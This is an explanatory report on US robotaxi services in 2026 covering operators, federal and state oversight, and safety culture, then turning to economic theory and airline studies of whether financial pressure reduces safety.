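# Corporate culture, profit pressure and trust in self-driving ride services

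## Driverless ride services, who runs them and who oversees them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Passengers book a ride through a phone app and pay the operator, the company that runs the service. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

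US law gives operators wide freedom to decide when a car is ready for the public and how much to disclose about it. A ride's safety may therefore depend on the company as well as the car. It is unclear how much an operator's culture, incentives, finances and past record affect the safety of its service, and whether they affect public trust in it.

### How a ride works

In a robotaxi, an automated driving system does the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defines this system in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. NHTSA sets US vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Robotaxis are Level 4 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, meaning that in certain circumstances the car does all the driving and needs no human ready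 to take over. The Level 2 features on many private cars also steer and brake, but the driver must stay fully engaged.

Robotaxis have cameras, and most also have radar and laser sensors. Software uses the sensor data to detect vehicles and people, predict where each will move, choose a path, and control the steering and brakes. It repeats these steps many times a second, always with incomplete information. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus, tracked only the front half, and drove into the bus.

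Engineers call the conditions in which a self-driving system is meant to work its operational design domain. These may include particular streets, speeds and weather. A driverless car has no human driver to judge that the fog has become too thick. Koopman and Widen point out that it must enforce its own limits by refusing trips that would take it outside them and responding safely when conditions change mid-trip. The company decides where its cars operate. In October 2026, Tesla drew its new Houston service area in the shape of a rocket, with 34 cars to cover it, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*.

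The software cannot handle some situations, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a fire engine. The car can then request remote assistance from staff who view its camera images and advise it, for instance by confirming that a lane is open. In some services, these staff can also steer the car, which brings its own risks. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report on a Tesla Model Y that Tesla filed as a remote-operator collision. Remote assistance also needs a working mobile network. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that came to a standstill, apparently because a nearby concert crowd had overloaded the network.

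Between rides the cars return to depots, where workers charge and clean them, check tyres and brakes, realign sensors and install new software. A robotaxi has no driver to notice a soft brake pedal or a smeared windscreen, so the operator has to catch such faults through onboard diagnostics and scheduled inspections.

### Decisions that rest with the company

Operators usually start with a safety driver in the car, an employee who must take over if the system fails. Removing that person is probably the most consequential step a service takes, and the company decides when to do it, though some states, including California, require a permit first. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in each car. Fourteen months later, outsiders were still trying to determine whether Tesla had removed those employees. Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving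 around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet "looks like" it is operating fully autonomously. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's own count of miles without a safety driver rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to more than a million by 3 September.

The company also sets the pace of expansion. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that, in late October 2026, Waymo was adding that area across five metropolitan areas within a week. New territory brings in more fares, but it also exposes the cars to junctions and local driving habits they have encountered less often.

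How cautiously the car drives depends partly on its settings. Engineers choose how large a gap to leave and how long to wait for a pedestrian who may or may not step out. An overly cautious car holds up traffic and takes longer over each fare. Koopman and Widen cite the other extreme, a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, against traffic law. Its maker changed this only through a recall.

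A company can halt its cars without waiting for a regulator's order. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its other markets, Sataua reported, although the order did not apply there.

Operators decide what to tell the public beyond the legal minimum. Waymo publishes its mileage but not its exact fleet size. Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes miles driven with an employee supervising.

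All these choices depend on what counts as safe enough. Companies set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk, and lets the writer of the safety case define "acceptable". That writer is normally the company, and Koopman and Widen observe that this approach gives the writer considerable latitude.

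### The operators at the end of 2026

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has also raised money from outside investors. By early September its service was open in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). Herger's German-language post reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, which include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for the ten largest markets add up to at least 3,600 cars.

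Tesla, a listed carmaker, pays for its service out of its general funds. It uses Model Y cars and, since September, the Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab runs in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla has announced a Miami launch for 10 December. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo drove seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally, although Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week in October.

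Amazon owns Zoox, which it bought for $1.2 billion. Zoox's box-shaped vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no driver's controls. The company had given free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and on 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared it to charge fares once it also has state and local approval (Associated Press, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). It planned to begin charging in Las Vegas in August. The Associated Press gave NHTSA's cap as 2,500 vehicles over two years, but Popa's *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026) and Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) both give it as 2,500 a year. The yearly figure is more likely to be right, since Inland News Today took it from the agency's release.

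Uber developed its own self-driving cars until it sold that business to the start-up Aurora, in a deal it announced in December 2020. Uber is now a booking platform and takes a share of the fare. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber's app, so they deal with a different company from the one whose system drives them. General Motors, which owned Waymo's former rival Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

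In China the main operators are Apollo Go, which the search company Baidu owns, and two younger firms, Pony.ai and WeRide. Both younger firms listed their shares on Nasdaq in late 2024 and in Hong Kong a year later. They depend more directly on investors than Waymo, Zoox and Apollo Go, which can draw on parent companies that earn their profits from other businesses.

### Federal and state oversight

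No federal agency has to approve the safety of a new car model before it goes on sale in the United States. Under a system known as self-certification, NHTSA writes the standards, each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them, and the agency may check afterwards (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026). The standards consist mostly of tests for particular features of conventional vehicles and do not measure how well an automated driving system drives.

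NHTSA has only begun to fill that gap. In July 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, spoke of identifying "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them, with final rules due before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The White House budget office (OMB) lists the first step as a request for public comment.

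Two companies with similar vehicles took different routes through this system. Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption from the standards its vehicle could not meet. The agency granted it with conditions, over the objections of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group whose general counsel told the Associated Press that "there really was no data behind the promises". Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, and *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the two approaches. On 3 September 2026, the day the car entered commercial service, the agency opened an audit of about 1,000 vehicles. According to the opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), investigators will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla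 Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the reply contains no information.

Once cars are on the road, NHTSA's main tool is the recall, a formal safety correction that is often a software update for a robotaxi. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall, and the agency can investigate and press for one if it sees a pattern of incidents. To find these patterns, it relies heavily on the Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, an airbag deployment or a tow-away. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in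 some circumstances if it is lower. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it extended the deadline because the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began days later.

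The order still gives companies a good deal of discretion over what they disclose. It defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company need not report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance or drives into closed roadworks without hitting anything. A company may also ask NHTSA to keep its written account of a crash confidential. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company must pass on new information it receives but need not seek further details. Companies also don't have to report how many cars they run or how far they drive, and crash rates can't be calculated without mileage. To compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at an insurers' research institute, had to use mileage from Waymo itself. They also read each crash narrative to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported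 the crash to the police, and only 22 per cent clearly or possibly qualified. Raw totals can therefore make a company that reports every minor crash look worse than human drivers, who seldom report them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the NTSB (2019) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It also urged Arizona to have experts review a company's plan for managing risk before granting it a testing permit. The NTSB asks recipients of its recommendations to reply within 90 days.

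States control access to their roads, and their requirements vary. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and running driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits for carrying passengers and charging them fares. The DMV can also restrict a permit, as it did with Waymo's in November.

### Safety culture, trust and trustworthiness

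After the Tempe crash, the NTSB identified the "inadequate safety culture" of Uber's self-driving division as one of the safety issues. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk. Nuclear experts popularised the phrase after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. US airlines must have a safety management system, which is more tangible than a safety culture. It is a company-wide procedure for finding, reducing and tracking risks, with named people responsible.

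A company can have a safety management system without a strong safety culture. Suppose an engineer notices that the cars brake late for cyclists at dusk. The system gives her a place to record the hazard and specifies which manager must deal with it. Whether she records it, and whether the manager will postpone a launch because of it, depends on the company's culture. Culture is also hard to inspect from outside, since a regulator can check written procedures more easily than how employees usually behave.

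Trust is the public's willingness to rely on a company, and trustworthiness is whether the company deserves it. The two don't always match, since people may avoid a careful operator or ride with a reckless one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that operators could earn more trust by being open about the limits of their cars and about the human staff who support them. This openness would also help passengers match their trust to what the cars can do.

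*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the standard account of why people trust an organisation. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control that party, and names three grounds for it. Ability is relevant skill, which for a ride service means running cars that drive well and fixing faults. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wishes one well apart from any profit motive; a passenger might look for it in an operator that gives up a week's fares to check a fault. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, such as telling regulators everything about a crash. The model describes perceptions, so people may see all three qualities in a company that does not deserve their trust.

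A passenger can tell whether a driverless car brakes gently and finds the right door, but not how likely it is to crash badly. If one service has a serious crash every five million miles and another has one every million, a passenger who rides ten miles a day has about a 0.07 per cent chance of a serious crash over a year with the first and 0.36 per cent with the second. The second service is five times as dangerous, but on either one more than 99 passengers in 100 would finish the year without a serious crash, so their own rides would not reveal the difference. Even the operator needs records from many millions of miles to measure it. Passengers therefore have to rely on the company to look for the danger and act on what it finds.

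## When theory predicts that money pressure will reduce safety

An operator that looks for dangers will sometimes find one shortly before a launch. It can postpone the launch and fix the problem, or launch on time and accept a higher chance of a bad crash. A company that cared only about money would wait if this inequality held:

(fall in the chance of a serious incident) × (liability + chance of exposure × loss of company value) > cost of delay

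Liability is what the company would owe the victims. The loss of company value is what its owners would lose if passengers stayed away, regulators withdrew permits or investors sold their shares. That loss occurs only with exposure, when outsiders learn how the company handled the danger. The cost of delay includes lost fares and the wages and interest the company pays while its cars stand idle.

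As an invented example, suppose that more testing would cut the chance of a serious incident from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. An incident would bring $50 million in liability and, if exposed, take $5 billion off the company's value. Delaying the launch would cost $300 million. If exposure is certain, waiting is worth 6 per cent of $5.05 billion, or $303 million, so the company waits. If the chance of exposure is 50 per cent, the car is just as dangerous, but waiting is worth only 6 per cent of $2.55 billion, or $153 million, so the company launches.

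With these numbers, the company waits only if it puts the chance of exposure above 99 per cent. Liability accounts for $3 million of the $303 million, so doubling it would hardly matter. At a 50 per cent chance of exposure, liability would have to exceed $2.5 billion for the company to wait. A fatal crash on a public street is hard to hide, but the public may never learn that engineers had warned of the fault.

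Discovery can also come late. General Motors concealed a defective ignition switch for ten years, and at least 124 people died, according to a trial lawyers' association that Cooper and Levy (2022) cite in *Fast or Accurate?*. Delay makes a loss count for less today. If the invented company discounts future losses at 10 per cent a year, losing $5 billion in ten years is equivalent to losing about $1.9 billion now. Waiting would then be worth about $119 million, and the company would launch even if it was sure of being found out.

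### Funders, bonuses and rivals

A funder's deadline can make delay as costly as losing the company. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes such a case in *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022). The head of a start-up must demonstrate a car with nobody at the wheel on public roads by 31 December, or the investors will withdraw. She has no safety case. She puts the odds of hurting nobody at about five in six. If the company folds, she will lose perhaps $1 billion in shares, while a settlement with a victim would cost a few million, so the demonstration is her better bet financially. Koopman calls the story "not entirely hypothetical" but does not attribute it to any company, so it illustrates how a deadline can create pressure but not how often this happens.

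In the invented example, a funder's threat to leave would raise the cost of delay from $300 million to the company's full value, say $5 billion. Even a delay that removed the entire 10 per cent risk would be worth only $505 million.

Most funding pressure is probably indirect. In *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), Koopman writes that traditional venture capital can commit a company to producing a product in five years, which he considers far too short to develop driverless cars and deploy them at scale. Owners who plan to sell the company or list its shares may also prefer visible progress, such as removing safety drivers, to safety work that brings benefits only after they have left. Koopman accepts that a company planning to run its service long term has reason to reach at least some level of safety.

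The person who decides when to launch may have different financial incentives from the company. Suppose an executive will receive $40 million for launching this year and owns shares that would lose $200 million in value after an exposed incident. Even if any incident were certain to be exposed, waiting would be worth only $12 million to her, so she launches even though the company would be better off waiting. Tesla's pay plan for its chief executive, Elon Musk, includes a target for the number of robotaxis in service. A bonus that also depended on the crash record would bring an executive's interests closer to the company's.

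Competition raises the cost of delay by an amount that depends on what the rival does. Suppose delay costs a company $100 million if its rival also waits, but $300 million if the rival launches and signs up the passengers. If waiting is worth $153 million, each company will do what it expects the other to do. Two companies that would both prefer to wait can therefore both launch early because each expects the other to launch. A rule that bound them equally would remove the problem. Koopman (2023) told a US House committee that companies had significant incentives to cut corners, and urged the federal government to make them follow their own industry's safety standards.

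The company's calculation also leaves out harm it never pays for. Suppose an incident would cost rivals and bystanders a further $2.5 billion. If the chance of exposure is 50 per cent, waiting is worth $303 million to everyone combined but still only $153 million to the company, so the company launches.

Economists call it moral hazard when a company takes more risk because others will bear the consequences. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, researchers at NASA, apply the term to an owner who introduces an autonomous system without accepting full responsibility for its failures. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, discusses moral hazard in driverless cars in *Automated Vehicles, Moral Hazards & The "AV Problem"* (2023). In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that an early launch may expose today's road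 users to extra risk so that the company can learn lessons that protect road users later.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

The inequality assumes that the company can pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when it cannot. A party is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance would not cover the damages a court might award. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to prevent that accident than one that causes $30,000 of harm.

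In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *ℓ* is the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)ℓ*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that must pay whenever it causes an accident, but whose assets *y* are smaller than *ℓ*, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead if it is neutral towards risk. It takes less care because reducing the chance of an accident saves it less than it saves society. Shavell proves that a company with few enough assets takes no care.

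Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $3 million sensor upgrade would cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The upgrade reduces expected harm by $4 million, so a company with at least $200 million buys it. A company with $100 million cannot lose more than that, so the upgrade reduces its own expected loss by only $2 million, which is too little to justify buying it.

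Alphabet and Amazon could easily pay the damages from a single crash, although victims may be unable to reach a parent company's assets if a subsidiary runs the service. A company is less likely to be able to pay if it is a start-up or if many of its cars fail at once. Koopman and Widen note that every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Borrowing can leave less money for victims, because secured lenders collect first if the company goes bankrupt.

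Insurance helps with part of this, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for damages that the person could not have paid without insurance. Once a company is insured, its level of care depends partly on what the insurer can check. An insurer can confirm that a car has a particular sensor more easily than it can judge how staff respond to near misses. If insurers cannot charge careless companies more, insurance may reduce care. Shavell (2005) later analysed two legal remedies, compulsory insurance and a minimum level of assets for anyone who engages in a risky activity.

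The liability rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less than due care, so some companies that could not cover the full harm still have reason to take due care. In Shavell's model, the legal standard is exactly the best level of care, which a court would find hard to identify for a new kind of driving system.

Heavier liability can also delay investment in safety. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a company that decides how much to invest in a driverless car's safety, when to launch it and what to charge. The model is calibrated to the US car market. When the company has to pay a larger share of all crash damage, its cars become safer in the long run. But it launches later and sells fewer cars at first, which gives it less reason to invest in safety early on. Very heavy liability could lead it to abandon the project. A negligence rule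 encourages early investment without reducing long-term safety. The model has no rival company developing driverless cars, so the results do not cover a race between operators.

### Reputation as a bond

A company that hopes to keep its customers has a reason to resist these pressures. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that reason is strong enough. They assumed that courts don't enforce promises about quality and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In their model, a firm can sell poor goods at the price of good ones until its customers find out and leave, so it will keep its promises only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

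Let *H* be the yearly profit from keeping promises, *C* the profit from one year of breaking them, and *r* the yearly interest rate. Keeping promises is more profitable as long as *C/H* is less than *(1 + r)/r*. At an interest rate of 5 per cent the limit is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest yearly profit. At 50 per cent, a rate that might suit an investor who wants to sell soon, the limit is 3, so impatient owners have less financial reason to keep promises.

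The fear of losing future profit keeps a firm honest only if its prices are above cost. Under perfect competition, an honest firm earns no extra profit, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers must pay somewhat more to be sure of good quality. Money that a firm has spent on its brand and cannot recover also gives customers some assurance. A robotaxi operator that loses money on every ride has only its hopes of future profit at stake, though these may make up most of its market value.

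In Klein and Leffler's basic model, customers discover poor quality after one purchase and every other customer learns of it at once. Robotaxi passengers learn very little about the risk of a serious crash from their own rides, so the threat of losing customers depends on crash reports, investigators and journalists. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that a firm needs a larger profit margin to stay honest if news spreads imperfectly. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may never have been a customer, and so can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

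Customers must also be able to tell firms apart. Klein and Leffler point out that if they cannot, one firm's poor quality reduces the whole industry's future sales, and that firm bears only part of the loss. In *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*, Widen and Koopman (2023) warned that a "myopic Robber Baron business philosophy" could erode trust in driverless cars before the cars had time to prove their worth. Surveys and experiments can test whether distrust of one operator spreads to others.

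### How a company loses sight of a risk

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows its risks and weighs them, but in many disasters the people in charge no longer saw the risk clearly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on several such cases to argue that builders of AI systems are repeating old mistakes.

One of their main examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets failed in the cold. A few engineers had warned repeatedly against launching at low temperatures, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch, described a "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation accepts a fault because nothing bad happens at first, and the fault looks more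 normal with each safe flight.

Experience can mislead a team about risk. If a shortcut has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time, a team has about a 60 per cent chance of taking it 50 times without one. The team may well conclude that the shortcut is safe. A robotaxi company could draw the same conclusion about cars that brake late for cyclists but have not yet hit one.

In the 1990s, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how money pressure can reduce safety without anyone choosing to take a risk. Managers look for ways to save money, and workers for ways to save effort. Each small saving moves the work closer to the limit of safe operation, and people may discover that limit only when they cross it. Kroll and colleagues take the phrase "drift towards failure" from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and connect it with neglected maintenance and lapses in following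 procedures.

Bad news may also fail to reach decision-makers or to change their minds. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues blame short-term profit incentives and a culture that rejected information threatening the bank's growth.

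Such habits change the estimates managers use when deciding whether to launch. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident is still 10 per cent, but managers believe it is 2 per cent and that waiting would cut it to 1 per cent. Even if exposure were certain, they would value waiting at only about $50 million, so they would launch in good faith.

Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of commercial pressure combined with missing information. Boeing developed the airliner to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and added a system that could push the nose down automatically. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to the system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful use in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the system worked differently in the 737 MAX in important ways,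 which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

Boeing had large assets and airline customers who had bought from it for decades, so by Klein and Leffler's reasoning it had a great deal to lose. This did not prevent the crashes. Its managers may have underestimated the danger or expected others to bear the loss; the short account in Kroll and colleagues does not establish which. A robotaxi operator would also be tempted to make the argument Boeing made to regulators, but a good record in one city or vehicle may be little evidence of safety in another.

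Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, which can show how pressure leads to an accident but not how often companies under similar pressure avoid one. The pressure also doesn't have to come from profit. At Chernobyl, operators postponed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the hazard the delay had created.

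The remedy depends on why managers launch an unsafe car. Larger penalties and better disclosure should influence managers who know the risk and launch for the money, but they will do much less to influence managers who believe the car is safe. In that case, someone close to the evidence needs the power to stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues argue that an objection holds only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive and accept the short-term loss.

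### When delay costs lives

Caution also causes harm if driverless cars are safer than people, because people go on driving and crashing while the cars are delayed. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* makes this point: "Here we must also ask to justify caution."

The best-known estimate comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation. They compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

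RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios from this work. If the cars arrive in 2020 at 10 per cent safer than human drivers and improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If they arrive only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000 by 2070. Most of the difference comes from introducing the cars 20 years earlier. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded the driverless vehicle company Nuro, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

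These figures are not forecasts. RAND explains that the model's user supplies the assumptions about how quickly people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve. In the model, waiting does no harm if the cars can improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

The argument is also much weaker for one company's launch than for a whole technology. Koopman and Widen give a US average of about one death per 74 million miles. Suppose a company's delay prevents 10 million miles of robotaxi travel, and people drive those miles instead. If the robotaxis would have been 10 per cent safer, the delay leads to about 0.014 additional deaths, or one for every 74 such delays. If they would have been 90 per cent safer, it leads to about 0.12. The deaths would reach RAND's totals only if the delay held back nationwide adoption of driverless cars for years.

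The argument also depends on the car already being safer than a human driver, and there is good evidence that Waymo's cars are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the company's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* calls for rapid expansion only once a manufacturer has "demonstrated a safety record like Waymo's". A competitor with different software cannot rely on Waymo's record.

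A new operator has to make its first launch decision before it has such a record. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) treats this as the central difficulty, because the company must judge before deployment whether the car will be safer than a human driver. The pressure to launch does not help with that judgement, since the invented company loses the same $300 million by waiting, whether its car is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

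Whether a self-driving car appears safe also depends on which human-driven cars it is compared with. Koopman and Widen warn that a new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car on the road even if its self-driving software makes it less safe than the same car with a person driving. They also object to looking only at total deaths, and quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that people might reject driverless cars that saved 1,000 car occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians.

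RAND's scenarios also depend on cars becoming safer as they drive more miles, which happens only if the company investigates and corrects its failures. A company that suppresses bad news may add miles without learning much from them, and one serious crash could then damage the whole industry. Kalra warned that a backlash, even against a relatively safe car, could bring the industry to a halt and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought companies should probably launch when their cars' safety is somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

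## Statistical studies from airlines, trucking and other industries

Too few companies run robotaxis for statistics to show whether the richer or better-managed ones crash less. Four operators can be ranked by safety in 24 ways, so that ranking would match their ranking by wealth one time in 24 by chance alone. Airlines, truck companies and factories have decades of records on both finances and accidents. Researchers have used those records to test whether financial pressure reduces safety, as theory predicts.

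### Airline profits and accidents

Airline accident rates kept falling after the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, despite critics' warnings that competition would make airlines cut corners on safety. Nancy Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991) cites a comparison of established airlines before and after the change, in which accidents per million departures fell by 54 per cent and those that began with equipment failure fell by 71 per cent. But flying was becoming safer anyway as technology improved, and an industry average cannot show whether poorer airlines took more risks than richer ones.

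Golbe (1986) compared profitability and accidents among 11 large US airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70. Rose reports that the more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. With so few airlines and such rare accidents, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

A much larger study, Rose (1990), *Profitability and Product Quality*, found a link between airlines' profitability and their accidents. It followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, a period in which they had roughly 980 accidents involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Rose compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin in the year before, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She used the earlier year because repairs and lost bookings after a crash reduce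 profits, which could make it look as if low profits had caused the crash.

Rose's equation was:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included flight length, the airline's experience, the share of international flights, Alaskan weather and the calendar year. She estimated *b* at −0.969. If the margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, one standard deviation in her sample, the accident rate fell by about 7.4 per cent. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise. If profit had no effect, chance would produce a figure at least that far from zero about 7 per cent of the time.

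When Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, the estimated effect of profit on accidents became larger and more precise. This is evidence against the idea that some airlines simply have competent managers who both make money and prevent accidents, but it doesn't rule that out, because an airline can change its managers and then improve or worsen in both profit and safety.

Profit seemed to matter most for the smaller airlines. A margin 5 points higher was associated with roughly 10 to 13 per cent fewer accidents at these airlines, but had no clear effect at the largest. The accident figures were too sparse to confirm this difference, so Rose also examined incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The incident data showed a clear difference between the groups. The same increase in margin was associated with about 20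 per cent fewer reported incidents at the smallest airlines and 10 to 12 per cent fewer at mid-sized ones. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents.

That last result may reflect differences in reporting more than differences in danger. An airline can hardly hide a crash, but it has some choice over what to call an incident, and Rose points out that safety-conscious airlines may report more incidents. If struggling small airlines reported fewer of their incidents, the link between low profits and danger at those airlines would be stronger than she measured.

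Rose suggests that large airlines can raise money more easily and that regulators may watch them more closely, so a bad year leaves their safety spending largely intact. Large airlines may also differ too little in safety for profit to explain much. Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that market failures give airlines little reason to compete on safety, so mainstream airlines offer much the same level of it. Golbe had studied only large airlines, which may be why she found no link between profit and safety.

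Borrowed money can pay for newer aircraft, but it also leaves an airline's owners with less to lose. In *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) modelled the accident counts of Canadian carriers. They found that the benefit of investment outweighed moral hazard at carriers in good financial condition, while the reverse was true at carriers in difficulty. This fits the theory about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. However, carriers choose their own debts, and one in trouble may also fly older aircraft or harder routes.

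In 2013, Peter Madsen published a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, covering 915 accidents. He found that the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target. According to his university, BYU, each 10 per cent deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. The pattern held when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents. Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without noticing, and he does not think managers consciously trade safety for profit.

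Madsen's account could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Higher profits would go with fewer accidents in a sample of airlines mostly above their targets, and with more accidents in a sample mostly below them. His account also contradicts part of the earlier work, since an airline with heavy losses should be relatively safe according to Madsen and relatively dangerous according to Dionne and colleagues. One weakness is that he had to infer each airline's target from its past results. Another is that the accidents he counted ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart striking a plane, so the 7 per cent may not apply to the worst ones.

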